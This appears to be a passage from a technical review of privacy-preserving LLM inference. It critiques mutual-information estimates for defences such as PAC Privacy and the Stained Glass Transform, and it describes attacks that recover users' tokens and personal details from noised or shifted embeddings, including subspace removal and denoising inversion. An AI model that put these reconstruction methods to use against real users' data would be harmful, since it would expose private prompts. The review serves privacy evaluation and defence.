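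The total noise is (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)²/(2B), so less noise is needed when the representation varies in only a few directions. The worst case is an embedding that varies equally in all 1,280 directions. Keeping every attacker's accuracy on a uniform token below 1% requires a budget of about 0.06 nats. For that embedding, the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate would have to be about 103 times the signal's. If the embedding varied equally in only ten directions, it would have to be about nine times the signal's.

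### Estimating the covariance from too few samples

The defender usually has to estimate the covariance by running the device's layers on sample inputs. With 1,000 samples of a 1,280-coordinate representation, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 281 directions. The formula would add no noise in those directions, even if the true signal varies there.

Xiao and Devadas prevent this by adding a safety margin to every estimated variance. They prove that with enough simulations, the noise meets the budget with any chosen confidence, if the representation's length never exceeds a known limit. A larger margin adds more noise but requires fewer simulations. Their theorem leaves one constant unspecified, so it shows how the number of simulations must grow but not how many a defender needs.

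The paper does give an explicit number of simulations for a simpler method, which adds equal noise in every direction. If representations have length at most r and the safety margin on their average squared distance is c, then 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c² simulations are enough for confidence 1 − γ. With r = 1, c = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, this is about 553,000 simulations.

This difficulty does not arise when the secret has few possible values. In the private prediction system of Zhu and colleagues, the secret is one of 128 subsets of the training data, so they compute the covariance exactly. For larger problems, they mention sampling until the estimated variances settle as a practical alternative, but the samples could still miss a rare group of inputs.

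### Inputs that change after deployment

Even a perfect covariance describes only the inputs the defender expected, so PAC Privacy's guarantee can fail if users start sending different ones.

Suppose the device in the example keeps its noise variances of 12 and 4, but users begin writing in another language and the variance along the second direction rises from 1 to 25. The upper bound on leakage rises from 0.39 to 1.27 nats, and the device leaks that full amount if the new signal is Gaussian. For a secret with a prior success rate of 1%, the limit on an attacker's success rises from 19% to 42%. The device could monitor the covariance of its clean representations, but it would detect the change only after sending some of the affected messages.

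The bound on mutual information holds for every distribution with a given covariance, so it remains valid after any distribution shift that doesn't increase the variance in any direction. The attacker's prior success rate can still rise, for instance if most users start asking the same question, and the limit on the posterior success rate would rise with it.

A device can also limit the length of its representations. If no vector is longer than r, the variances along all directions add up to at most r². With equal noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates, the mutual information is then at most

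(d/2) ln(1 + r²/(dσ²)) nats

for every possible distribution of inputs. In the running example of 128,256 tokens, whose embeddings have 1,280 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, the longest vector should have a squared length of about 1,510. With noise of variance 100, this limit is 7.5 nats per token, compared with 6.4 when all tokens are equally likely. Protection against shift is cheap in this case because the vectors have similar lengths. It would cost much more if a few were far longer than the rest.

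### Outputs that form clusters

An error in the covariance can make the upper bound too low, which is dangerous. When the clean outputs form clusters, the bound is valid but too high, so the defender may add more noise than necessary.

The simplest case is a bit sent as +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise. The bit can't carry more than ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, but the upper bound accounts only for its variance. The exact values below come from numerical integration.

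| Noise standard deviation | Ceiling (nats) | Exact mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

The gap between the upper bound and the exact value is large when the noise is small and the two clusters are clearly separate. As the noise grows, the output gets closer to a single Gaussian, and the bound approaches the exact value. The same happens for any representation of limited length, so clustering leads to little unnecessary noise when the budget is strict enough.

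In *PACZero*, Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by making the output simple enough to calculate its mutual information exactly. They fine-tune a language model on a secret subset of the training data and release one bit per step, the direction in which to adjust the model. They set the noise using the exact mutual information, a one-dimensional integral, instead of the variance. When all the candidate subsets give the same bit, they release it without noise. Randomly flipping the bit usually worked at least as well as adding Gaussian noise, because training uses only the sign of the noised value, so the information in its size is wasted.

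Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani accept the extra noise in their text generator and use the standard Gaussian calibration throughout.

### Residual-PAC Privacy

In *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) try to recover the privacy budget wasted when the upper bound exceeds the true mutual information. They measure this gap by D(P‖G), the divergence between the actual output distribution P and the Gaussian G with the same mean and covariance. The proof of the upper bound discards this term. The gap varies between mechanisms, so two mechanisms calibrated to the same budget can leak different amounts. Raising the budget can even reduce the true leakage if the gap grows by more than the budget does.

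One of Zhang and Vorobeychik's remedies is to estimate the gap and subtract it from the ceiling. They train a critic with the same formula MINE uses. A weak critic underestimates the gap, but that error is safe here because the defender then subtracts too little and the result is still an upper bound. They also subtract a margin for sampling error, which makes the bound valid with a chosen confidence.

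Their main proposal, Residual-PAC Privacy, sets a minimum for the uncertainty that remains, H(X|Y), instead of a maximum for the information that leaks. If H(X) is known, the two are equivalent. Training alternates between two steps:

1. A decoder learns to assign high probability to the true input x after seeing the noised output y. Its average loss, −ln π(x|y), where π is the probability or density it assigns, serves as the estimate of H(X|Y).
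2. The noise distribution changes to reduce the total noise, with a penalty when the decoder's loss differs from the target.

Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that this finds the least noise for a given budget if the decoder is optimal. Apart from sampling error, a real decoder's average loss is never below the true H(X|Y). A weak decoder therefore leads us to overestimate the remaining uncertainty and underestimate the leakage, which is also the danger of using a lower bound on mutual information as an upper bound.

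They tested the method by adding noise to the final scores of four classifiers, three for images and one for news articles (AG-News). The table gives the total noise variance for their method and for whichever of two Gaussian calibrations needed less. The last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the least mutual information that permits the accuracy they report for their own method. It comes from the inequality d(p‖q) ≤ I, assuming blind guesses are right 10% of the time for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100, 11% for MNIST and 25% for AG-News.

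| Data | Budget (nats) | Noise, Gaussian calibration | Noise, Residual-PAC | Accuracy, Residual-PAC | Least possible leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 728 | 311 | 58.7% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 24,657 | 2,327 | 27.5% | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 24,973 | 1,063 | 45.1% | 1.39 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 3,737 | 215 | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| AG-News | 8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 94.6% | 1.12 |
| AG-News | 0.02 | 9,841 | 29 | 86.8% | 0.85 |

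Three of these results cannot have met their budgets, although the savings look enormous at strict budgets. Anyone who sees the noised scores can read off the predicted class, so the scores must carry at least as much information as the prediction accuracy requires. On AG-News, a budget of 0.02 nats allows an accuracy of at most 34%. The two Gaussian calibrations scored 33.6% and 34.9%, roughly at this limit, while Residual-PAC scored 86.8% and must have leaked more than 40 times its budget. The CIFAR-10 results pass this test, but they may still have exceeded their budgets.

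A separate experiment on measurements of rice grains points to the decoder as the cause. The secret was which records went into an average, and the targets imply that it had an entropy of 20.8 nats. At the strictest budget, the decoder estimated the remaining uncertainty at 27.7 nats. Seeing an output can't increase the average uncertainty, so this decoder did worse than guessing without the output. Zhang and Vorobeychik interpret estimates above the target as a sign that the mechanism is more private than necessary.

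The savings at looser budgets are more believable but less consistent. Zhang and Vorobeychik say their method needed the least noise everywhere, but their figures show that a Gaussian calibration needed less at budgets of 20 to 40 nats on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 to 9 nats on AG-News.

### Finite datasets as mixtures of Gaussians

A defender who can list every possible input knows more than the covariance of the output. Each input xᵢ, with probability wᵢ, produces a Gaussian cloud of outputs with density g(y; xᵢ), so the density of the output is

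p(y) = Σ wᵢ g(y; xᵢ).

As Roberts and colleagues point out, this mixture is the exact distribution for a finite dataset. Its entropy has no simple formula, but the defender can draw noised outputs, calculate ln p(y) for each and average the results. The sampling error shrinks as the number of draws grows.

The mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of the individual clouds and at most that average plus the entropy of the input. Roberts and colleagues quote the average alone as an upper bound, which can't be right because mutual information could then never be positive.

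For a single token, each draw requires the distances to 128,256 embeddings, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly. There are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts, so for whole prompts a defender would have to use a sample, and the calculation would be exact only for prompts drawn from that sample. It assumes that the attacker already has the list of sampled prompts and only needs to pick the right one, so with 10,000 equally likely prompts it can't give more than 9.2 nats, which is less than a single token can contain. A real user's prompt probably isn't on the list, and its noised representation may leak far more.

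### Averaging over random pairs

Calculating p(y) means comparing each output with every possible input. A shortcut is to compare it with one other input x′, chosen at random, and average −ln g(y; x′) over many such pairs. CLUB does this when it has the exact probabilities. The shortcut takes the logarithm of each density before averaging, whereas the exact entropy averages the densities first, so by Jensen's inequality the shortcut can only overstate the entropy, and therefore the mutual information.

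If every input gets the same Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each coordinate, the shortcut's estimate of the mutual information simplifies to

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/σ²,

the sum of the signal-to-noise ratios. This is always at least twice the log-determinant ceiling, since ½ ln(1 + x) is at most x/2. The next table applies both formulas to the running example of a token with 1,280 embedding coordinates of variance 1. The last column is the ceiling or the 11.76 nats in a token, whichever is lower.

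| Noise standard deviation | Random pairs (nats) | Log-determinant ceiling (nats) | Most the token can leak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1,280 | 444 | 11.76 |
| 0.1 | 128,000 | 2,954 | 11.76 |

With heavy noise, the clouds overlap almost completely and the shortcut gives about twice the true value. With light noise, the center of a randomly chosen input's cloud is nearly always many standard deviations from the output, so the output's density under that cloud is almost zero and its logarithm is a very large negative number. The exact calculation avoids this because its average density includes the cloud that produced the output.

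Xiao and Devadas's method of adding equal noise relies on random pairs. In the two-direction example, it would require a noise variance of 20 in each direction, a total of 40 instead of 16. They also describe a more accurate method that averages the densities of several random inputs before taking the logarithm. Its estimate is still too high. It improves as the number of inputs grows, but slowly when the clouds are far apart. With a noise standard deviation of 1, averaging over 1,024 random tokens would lower the estimate only from 1,280 to about 1,100 nats.

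Adding the true input to the random ones would remove the huge values, but it would also cap the estimate at ln K for a batch of K inputs, as with InfoNCE, and turn the upper bound into a lower bound.

The overstatement has no limit if the device adds different amounts of noise to different inputs. An input with very little noise has a very narrow cloud, and any other input's output can be millions of that cloud's standard deviations away. Roberts and colleagues, who use random pairs to train the Stained Glass Transform, report a mutual information of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ for one version they trained without this penalty.

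## Whether low reported values go with failed attacks

An estimate of mutual information can be far from the true value and still be useful if defences with lower estimates are harder to attack. Three studies report this pattern. In tests of the Stained Glass Transform on language models, however, the estimates and the attack results often disagreed, and the reasons for this affect how published estimates should be interpreted.

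### Membership inference

The two older studies, from 2020 and 2021, are now mostly of historical interest. Both tested image classifiers and used estimators that are unreliable in high dimensions.

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility*, started with a theorem. An attacker sees a network's outputs Y and has to say, for each of n candidate records, whether it was in the training set D. The chance of making more than α mistakes is at least

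(H(D) − I(D;Y) − 1 − log₂ V)/(n − log₂ V),

with all quantities in bits, where V is the number of ways to choose at most α of the n records. The less information the outputs carry about the training set, the more mistakes the attacker must make.

They then compared estimated mutual information with the success of attacks that use shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The table gives the highest and lowest estimates for each image collection, with the success rate of the strongest attack.

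| Images | Highest estimate (nats) | Attack success | Lowest estimate (nats) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.01 | 83% | 1.17 | 65% |
| Traffic signs | 2.29 | 98% | 1.21 | 46% |
| House numbers | 1.09 | 98% | 0.40 | 47% |

The correlation between estimated mutual information and attack success was 0.966 for CIFAR-10. For the other two datasets it was 0.996 and 0.955, though the paper is inconsistent about which value belongs to which dataset. Three correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each is based on only about four networks.

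The agreement disappears across datasets, so the estimate alone could not be used to predict whether the attack would work. Estimates of about 1.1 or 1.2 nats corresponded to attack success rates of 98% on house numbers, 65% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on traffic signs.

The estimates also can't be the quantity in the theorem. If half the candidates are members, chosen independently, being right about 82% of them requires at least 0.32 bits per record. The highest CIFAR-10 estimate, 2.01 nats or 2.9 bits, would be enough for only about nine records. Jha and colleagues' estimator works on individual images and outputs, so it seems to measure how much an output reveals about the image that produced it, rather than about whether that image was in the training set.

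### Adaptive Noise Injection

Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, added noise to images before sending them to a server. A small network on the device looks at each image x and chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The device then sends

w × x + (1 − w) × v,

where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1. Training rewards correct answers on the server's task and low weights. For smile detection, the network learned to keep the area around the mouth and drown out most of the rest.

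They compared this with Cloak, an earlier defence that draws its noise from the same distribution for every image. For each defence they varied the balance between accuracy and noise. They then trained a separate network to infer something the user hadn't meant to reveal. They estimated the mutual information between the original and noised images with the toolbox that Mireshghallah and colleagues had used for Shredder.

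On handwritten digits, the server had to determine whether the digit was below 5, while the attacker tried to identify the digit. When the server was 98% accurate, the attacker succeeded 97.8% of the time against Cloak and 48% against Adaptive Noise Injection. Knowing only whether the digit is below 5 would give a success rate of about 20%, so 48% is still a considerable leak. At a given accuracy, Adaptive Noise Injection also had lower estimated mutual information than Cloak, on digits and on all the other image collections.

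This is better evidence than a correlation within one defence, because the two defences work differently and the same one did better on both measures. But with only two defences, this is a single comparison. Kariyappa and colleagues plot trade-off curves and don't calculate a correlation. They also divide each mutual information estimate by the estimated entropy of the images, so you need to know that entropy to convert the plotted values into a limit on the attacker.

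### Gradients that leak before training starts

*Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies gradients, the adjustments a network computes from its training data. Devices that train a model together often share gradients, and an attacker can search for an image that would have produced the same gradient. This experiment adds no noise.

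They used MINE to estimate the mutual information between images and gradients at seven points in the training of each of four networks, and subtracted the estimate for mismatched pairs. They say the corrected estimate correlates strongly with attack performance, but they give no coefficient. The last column below gives the coefficient, calculated from their figures. Reconstruction quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher means a closer copy.

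| Network | Estimate in nats: untrained, highest, final | Reconstruction quality at the same points | Correlation over all seven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.03, 4.15, 3.31 | 15.1, 12.4, 8.1 | −0.67 |
| AlexNet | −0.001, 3.02, 1.42 | 15.7, 9.9, 8.6 | −0.54 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.0003, 1.70, 1.40 | 32.3, 19.4, 19.3 | −0.87 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.0006, 2.27, 1.28 | 42.8, 32.0, 16.7 | −0.41 |

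These figures use the simpler of the two gradient-compression methods. All four correlations have the wrong sign, with lower estimates accompanying more successful attacks. The attack worked best on untrained networks, where the estimate was almost zero. For the multilayer perceptron, an estimate of 0.0006 nats went with a typical error of 0.7% of the brightness range, so the reconstruction was close to a perfect copy of the photograph.

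The true mutual information cannot have been near zero if the attacker could recover the picture. MINE gives a lower bound, and here its critic receives the image only through the network's intermediate layers, which are random before training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the early reconstructions contradict the trend and suggest that small random weights make gradients easier to exploit. That may explain why the attack succeeds, but the estimate is still too low.

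The claim of a strong correlation fits the later part of training better, when the mutual information estimate and the reconstruction quality both decline. But reconstruction quality declines through most of training, so any other quantity that falls late in training would also appear to predict it.

### Varying one thing at a time

A similar problem affects any study that takes one defence and increases the noise. Attack success and mutual information both fall, but so do the signal-to-noise ratio, the Fisher information and the reciprocal of the noise's standard deviation. All of these measures rank the noise settings in the same order, so the study can't show that mutual information predicts attack success better than the noise setting does.

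None of the three studies is quite this simple. Jha and colleagues don't say how their networks differ. If the networks differ mainly in training time, overfitting could account for differences in both the estimate and the attack's success. Kariyappa and colleagues vary the noise within each defence but also compare two defences, and Meng and colleagues vary only training time. The near-perfect correlations that Deng and colleagues found for FSInfo have a similar weakness, because each is calculated from four split points of a single network.

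Correlation also doesn't show that the values are correct. An estimator that always returned a hundredth of the true mutual information would correlate with it perfectly, but the limits on attack success calculated from it would be far too low. A stronger test is whether the estimates correctly rank defences that hide information in different ways. If the estimates come with upper limits on attack success, one can also check whether any attack exceeds them.

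### How the Stained Glass Transform works

Roberts and colleagues make such a test possible. They work at Protopia AI, which sells the Stained Glass Transform, and trained the transform with six different losses.

The transform runs on the user's device. For each token embedding x, a learned network reads the whole prompt and produces a shift μ and a separate noise variance for every coordinate. The device sends

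x̃ = x + μ + Gaussian noise with those variances.

The same word therefore gets a different shift and different noise in different prompts. The language model on the server stays unchanged. Training penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities for the clean and transformed prompts.

The full loss adds three privacy terms:

- The mutual information term takes a noised embedding x̃, made from one input with noise covariance Σ, and compares it with a randomly chosen input x′ that has shift μ′ and covariance Σ′. It is the average of ln(det Σ′/det Σ) + (x̃ − x′ − μ′)ᵀ Σ′⁻¹ (x̃ − x′ − μ′). This falls when the clouds of possible outputs for different inputs overlap more and have similar shapes.
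- The absolute cosine term penalises any alignment between x̃ and x, in the same direction or the opposite one. Roberts and colleagues had noticed that training on mutual information slowly made the two perpendicular, and added this term to speed that up.
- The norm term keeps the shifted embedding's length close to the median length in the embedding table.

They report that learning the noise was necessary. Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every embedding lowered scores on standard benchmarks by 20 percentage points before it began to stop the nearest-neighbour attack.

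### Six losses and two attacks

The ablation used Llama 3.2 1B to compare versions trained with different parts of the loss. Roberts and colleagues trained each version for about six hours on 15% of one collection of instructions and answers, then measured leakage on another. They used the inequality d(p‖q) ≤ I, with q = 1/128,256, to convert each mutual information estimate into an upper bound on attack success.

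One of the two simple attacks was the nearest-neighbour attack. The other ranked all the tokens by distance from the noised embedding and guessed the token at the rank where the true token had appeared most often in training examples.

| Privacy terms in the loss | Estimate (nats) | Stated ceiling | Tokens recovered, nearest neighbour | Tokens recovered, rank-aware | Change in benchmark score (points) |
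|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.11 | 12.69% | 7.00% | 7.00% | −1.97 |
| Mutual information | 1.48 | 16.39% | 65.57% | 65.57% | −0.72 |
| Mutual information and absolute cosine | 1.91 | 20.56% | 18.77% | 18.77% | −2.44 |
| Noise entropy | 22.19 | 100% | 11.59% | 11.59% | −13.84 |
| Absolute cosine | 6 × 10⁹ | 100% | 5.10% | 5.10% | −0.01 |
| Cosine | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 100% | 0.02% | 96.79% | −5.49 |

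(The text of the paper gives the largest estimate to the absolute cosine version, but its table gives it to the cosine version.)

The version trained only on mutual information had the second-lowest estimate, yet the nearest-neighbour attack recovered almost two thirds of its tokens, four times the stated ceiling. The same attack recovered only one token in twenty from the absolute cosine version, whose estimate was in the billions. Across all six versions, the rank correlation between the estimate and nearest-neighbour recovery is −0.66, so higher estimates tended to go with less successful attacks. Using the better of the two attacks for each version gives a correlation of 0.20. Six points are too few for either correlation to mean much, but there's no sign of the near-perfect agreement in the earlier studies.

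The cosine version shows that a single attack can be misleading. Its loss rewards a negative cosine, so the transform learned to send nearly the opposite of each embedding. As a result, the true token was almost never the nearest one, but it was nearly always at the far end of the ranking, and an attacker who noticed this could recover 97% of the tokens. The enormous estimate therefore correctly indicated leakage, although its actual value was meaningless.

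### One coordinate or the whole embedding

The main reason for the mismatch is that the estimates describe individual coordinates of the embedding, not whole tokens. Roberts and colleagues calculated mutual information this way to cope with the high dimension, and they say that their ceilings apply to reconstructing individual coordinates. An attacker sees all the coordinates together, 2,048 of them in Llama 3.2 1B.

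Suppose an embedding's 2,048 coordinates are independent Gaussians with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02, so that each carries about 0.0099 nats. Together they can carry up to 20.3 nats, more than the 11.76 nats in a token, so the inequality doesn't limit how many tokens an attacker could recover. For embeddings drawn at random with these properties, the nearest-neighbour attack would recover well over 90% of tokens, because two embeddings typically lie about nine noise standard deviations apart. Someone who put the per-coordinate value of 0.01 nats into the inequality with the uniform prior would wrongly conclude that an attacker could recover at most 0.2%.

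To keep the total below 11.76 nats in this example, each coordinate would have to carry less than 0.006 nats. The lowest estimate in the ablation, 1.11, is almost 200 times as high.

Real coordinates are not independent, so multiplying the information in one coordinate by 2,048 doesn't give the information in the whole embedding. If every coordinate repeated the same information, the embedding would carry only as much as one coordinate. By the data-processing inequality, it can never carry less. The true information in a coordinate is therefore a lower bound on the information in the embedding, but limiting what attacks can achieve requires an upper bound.

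The estimates can also be too high, because the random-pair shortcut that Roberts and colleagues use can overstate a coordinate's mutual information without limit. But a value for one coordinate understates the mutual information for the whole token, so a published figure with both errors could be above or below the token's true value.

The three largest estimates can't be true values for a token, because they exceed the maximum of 11.76 nats. A noised embedding could in principle carry information about neighbouring tokens, since the transform reads the whole prompt, but an estimate of 6 billion nats would require a prompt of about 500 million tokens.

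### Common tokens and the prior

The stated ceilings also assume a uniform prior, which is far too low for real text. The uniform prior doesn't fit a single coordinate very well either. Embedding tables usually store each number in 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 values, so many tokens must share a value.

Suppose instead that the most common token makes up 5% of the text, so always guessing it succeeds 5% of the time. The table recalculates three of the ceilings with this prior, treating each estimate as if it covered the whole token. The third row is for a 70-billion-parameter model that Roberts and colleagues trained for longer.

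| Version | Estimate (nats) | Stated ceiling | Ceiling with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mutual information only | 1.48 | 16.4% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, all three terms | 1.11 | 12.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all three terms | 0.26 | 3.5% | 27% |

With a 5% prior, recovering 65.57% of the tokens no longer exceeds the ceiling for the first version. The prior alone could therefore explain the apparent contradiction, but it probably doesn't. By Fano's inequality, 1.48 nats per token is too little information to allow the observed recovery if the tokens' entropy is above about 6.2 nats (8.9 bits), which is likely for ordinary prose with a vocabulary this large.

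The inequality also gives a minimum leakage for an observed success rate, as it did for Residual-PAC Privacy. If all tokens were equally likely, recovering 65.57% of them would require at least 7.1 nats per token, whatever the estimate. A weak attack is a much less useful check on an estimate. The 5.10% recovered from the absolute cosine version requires only 0.4 nats, but the true value could be as high as the maximum of 11.76.

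### Tokens that are displaced but still recoverable

The absolute cosine version probably leaks far more than the nearest-neighbour attack recovered. Its loss does not reward noise, and noise makes the language model less accurate, so training should shrink the noise. With almost no noise, the transform is close to a fixed function of the prompt, which moves the tokens away from their original positions but largely preserves their information.

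Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tested a similar design on Qwen3.8-27B. Their transform also adds a learned shift that depends on the whole prompt, and its loss also penalises the absolute cosine. Training included a small reward for noise, but they turned the noise off for the tests. On 96 short prompts, the nearest-neighbour attack failed on 59.7% of tokens.

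They then tried an attacker who can run the transform on prompts of their own choosing:

1. The attacker subtracts the clean embeddings from the transformed ones, which gives a collection of shifts.
2. A standard matrix decomposition finds the 64 directions in which the shifts vary most.
3. The attacker removes those directions from an intercepted prompt and looks up the nearest tokens using what remains.

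The attack recovered all 2,794 tokens. The embeddings have 5,120 coordinates, and the design confines the shifts to at most 1,024 dimensions, so most of each embedding passes through unchanged. The attack also worked in all 42 cases where the attacker's trained copy of the transform differed from the victim's.

Roopa and Roopa didn't measure mutual information, but it must have been close to the entropy of the prompts, because there was no noise and every token was recovered. Their result shows that a low nearest-neighbour score is compatible with complete leakage, and so with very high true mutual information. It doesn't prove that the absolute cosine version of the Stained Glass Transform would fail in the same way, because that version may have kept some noise and its shifts may cover more dimensions.

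Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. They rebuilt the Stained Glass Transform for Qwen2.5-14B from its published description. The nearest-neighbour attack recovered 11.12% of tokens, while a model trained to invert the transformed embeddings recovered 98.58%.

This result calls for some caution. Protopia AI hasn't released its code, so Lin and colleagues tested their own copy of its method, which they were comparing with a defence they had developed. The copy also damaged the language model badly, reducing its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from 81.95% to 30.30%. The original lowered scores by less than half a percentage point on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, so the copy clearly isn't equivalent. It still seems odd that an attacker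 could recover nearly everything from representations the language model could barely use. Lin and colleagues don't report a mutual information estimate for their copy.

### Larger models and personal data

Roberts and colleagues also used the full loss to train three larger models for two passes through the data, which took up to two days on as many as 512 GPUs.

| Model | Estimate (nats) | Stated ceiling | Tokens recovered, nearest neighbour | Change in benchmark score (points) |
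|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 3.54% | 1.78% | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.28 | 3.74% | 2.61% | −0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.23 | 3.03% | 5.05% | −0.29 |

All three had lower estimates than the full loss on the small model, lost less accuracy, and resisted the nearest-neighbour attack better. But Qwen3 32B had the lowest estimate of the three and the highest recovery, which was again above the stated ceiling.

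The ranks show a further weakness in the Qwen3 version. About 28% of its tokens were either among the 100 farthest from their noised embeddings or, probably in very few cases, ranked 51st to 100th nearest. This looks like a milder form of the reversal that ruined the cosine version. The rank-aware attack misses this because it uses a single rank. An attacker who used a language model to choose among the 100 farthest tokens might do much better. Roberts and colleagues suggest giving the mutual information term more weight for this model.

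The test on personal data again used Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts from PUPA, a collection that contains names, addresses and similar details. It used the nearest-neighbour attack and BeamClean, which also uses a language model. Another language model judged how much personal information the reconstructions contained. The two attacks gave almost identical results, so the table shows only those for the nearest-neighbour attack.

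| Privacy terms in the loss | Tokens recovered | Personal information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 76.6% | 97.6% |
| Mutual information and absolute cosine | 24.8% | 65.0% |
| All three | 13.2% | 47.0% |
| Absolute cosine | 2.3% | 1.6% |

With the full loss, the attacks recovered about one token in eight but nearly half of the personal information. Names and numbers may be easier to identify than other tokens, or a few correct tokens may be enough to reveal a detail. The personal information figure might also be too high. Its formula compares the share of personal information in the reconstruction with the share in the original, so an incorrect name could count as a recovered one. Either way, an average over all tokens is not a reliable guide to whether a specific detail, such as a user's address, is protected.

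The 13.2% of tokens recovered with the full loss is also slightly above the 12.69% ceiling stated for this version. The comparison isn't exact because Roberts and colleagues estimated that ceiling on other text, but users' prompts will also differ from the test data.

### Roberts and colleagues' explanation

Roberts and colleagues offer two explanations for the ablation results. The first is that mutual information is harder to optimise than a cosine. The small versions were trained only briefly, and the one trained on mutual information alone may not have converged. Roberts and colleagues point to the larger models, where the full loss protected tokens well after longer training.

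Short training could explain why that version leaked so much, but not why its estimate was low. If training had stopped before the information was gone, a good measure would have returned a high value, consistent with the attack's success. Roberts and colleagues trained all three larger models with the cosine and norm terms as well as the mutual information term. Without a large version trained on mutual information alone, or one trained without it, there's no way to tell which term protected those models.

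Their second explanation is that a high value indicates information that some other attack could exploit, even if the attacks tested so far have failed. This is right in principle. The cosine version is an example in their own data, and Roopa and Roopa provide another. This explanation means the absolute cosine version's good attack results don't count against mutual information as a measure.

But this argument can't explain an attack that beats the ceiling, because the inequality holds for every attack. When an attack does beat it, the estimate is wrong, the assumed prior is wrong, or the quantity measured differs from the one the attacker sees. In the Stained Glass results, the prior is certainly wrong and the quantities certainly differ, and the random-pair shortcut also distorts the estimate.

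The ablation is therefore evidence against these reported values, not against the inequality. It doesn't show how well the true mutual information would have predicted the attacks, because nobody calculated it for a whole token.

Someone with the trained transform could do that calculation for a model of this size by treating the output as a mixture of Gaussians. They would fix the rest of a prompt, run the transform once for each of the 128,256 tokens that could fill one position, and weight each token by its probability in that context. The result would be the joint information about that token for an attacker who already knows the context. For the absolute cosine version, it would probably be close to the token's full entropy. The published results are not enough to estimate it for the full loss, even roughly.

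## Whether stronger attackers overturn a defence that looked safe

Judging a defence only by the attacks people have tried on it can make it look safer than it is. Several defences that did well in such tests later failed against better attackers, although the defences had not changed. Relying on these tests alone still has real advantages, and one reason to do so is that reported values of mutual information are often unreliable.

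### The case for judging a defence by attacks

A tester can measure how well an attack works without estimating mutual information, by sending prompts through the defence, running the attack and counting the tokens it recovers. If the attack recovers 18% of 10,000 independent tokens, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, however many dimensions the representation has. Tokens in the same prompt aren't independent, so the real margin is wider, but the test still needs far fewer samples than a guaranteed estimate of mutual information.

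The test also measures the harm itself, so a tester worried about names and diagnoses can count how many the attack recovers. The result reflects how hard a defence is to break in practice, which mutual information does not measure. A successful attack proves that at least that much information leaks, because the best attacker must do at least as well. Successful attacks revealed that the ceilings stated for the Stained Glass Transform did not hold for whole tokens.

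Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, assess privacy by measuring how closely an attacker's reconstruction matches the prompt. Their device averages the representations of every four neighbouring tokens, adds Laplace noise and sends the result. In one example, the prompt describes a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis, and the attacker reconstructs a 28-year-old woman with asthma.

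A failed attack doesn't limit how much a better one could recover. If one attacker recovers far more than another from the same messages, the mutual information is the same for both, so the difference comes from how they use the messages and what else they know.

### Noise on sentence embeddings, 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, a program that recovers a text from a single embedding of it. The program guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target and corrects the guess, repeating this several times. Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding seemed to stop it. Kale and colleagues recount that a modest amount of noise lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap in word sequences with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100, from over 80 to around 10. Document search using the noised embeddings worked almost as well as before.

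The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and later researchers adopted the same value. In August 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues tested this noise level in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* against an attacker who accounts for the noise. The attacker knows nothing about the embedding model's design or weights but can submit texts and receive their noised embeddings. The attacker also knows that the noise is Gaussian and can estimate its standard deviation to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times. For each target text, the attacker sees only one noised embedding, so cannot average several copies to reduce the noise.

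Wang and colleagues first explain why Vec2Text fails. The target and the embedding of the current guess contain separate noise, so the difference between them has twice the noise variance of either one. For 768 coordinates, the noise in the difference has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 in one embedding. As the guess improves, the true difference shrinks until the noise dominates, and Vec2Text starts correcting errors that aren't there.

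Their remedy is to remove some of the noise first with a neural network h. Training such a network normally requires clean embeddings to compare with, which this attacker doesn't have. Wang and colleagues instead minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate,

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²,

where y is the noised embedding, d its number of coordinates and σ the noise's standard deviation. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how fast each output coordinate changes with the matching input coordinate. On average, the formula equals the squared distance from h(y) to the clean embedding, even though the clean embedding doesn't appear in it. A network that returns y unchanged has a divergence of d and therefore a risk of dσ², which is exactly the noise it leaves in.

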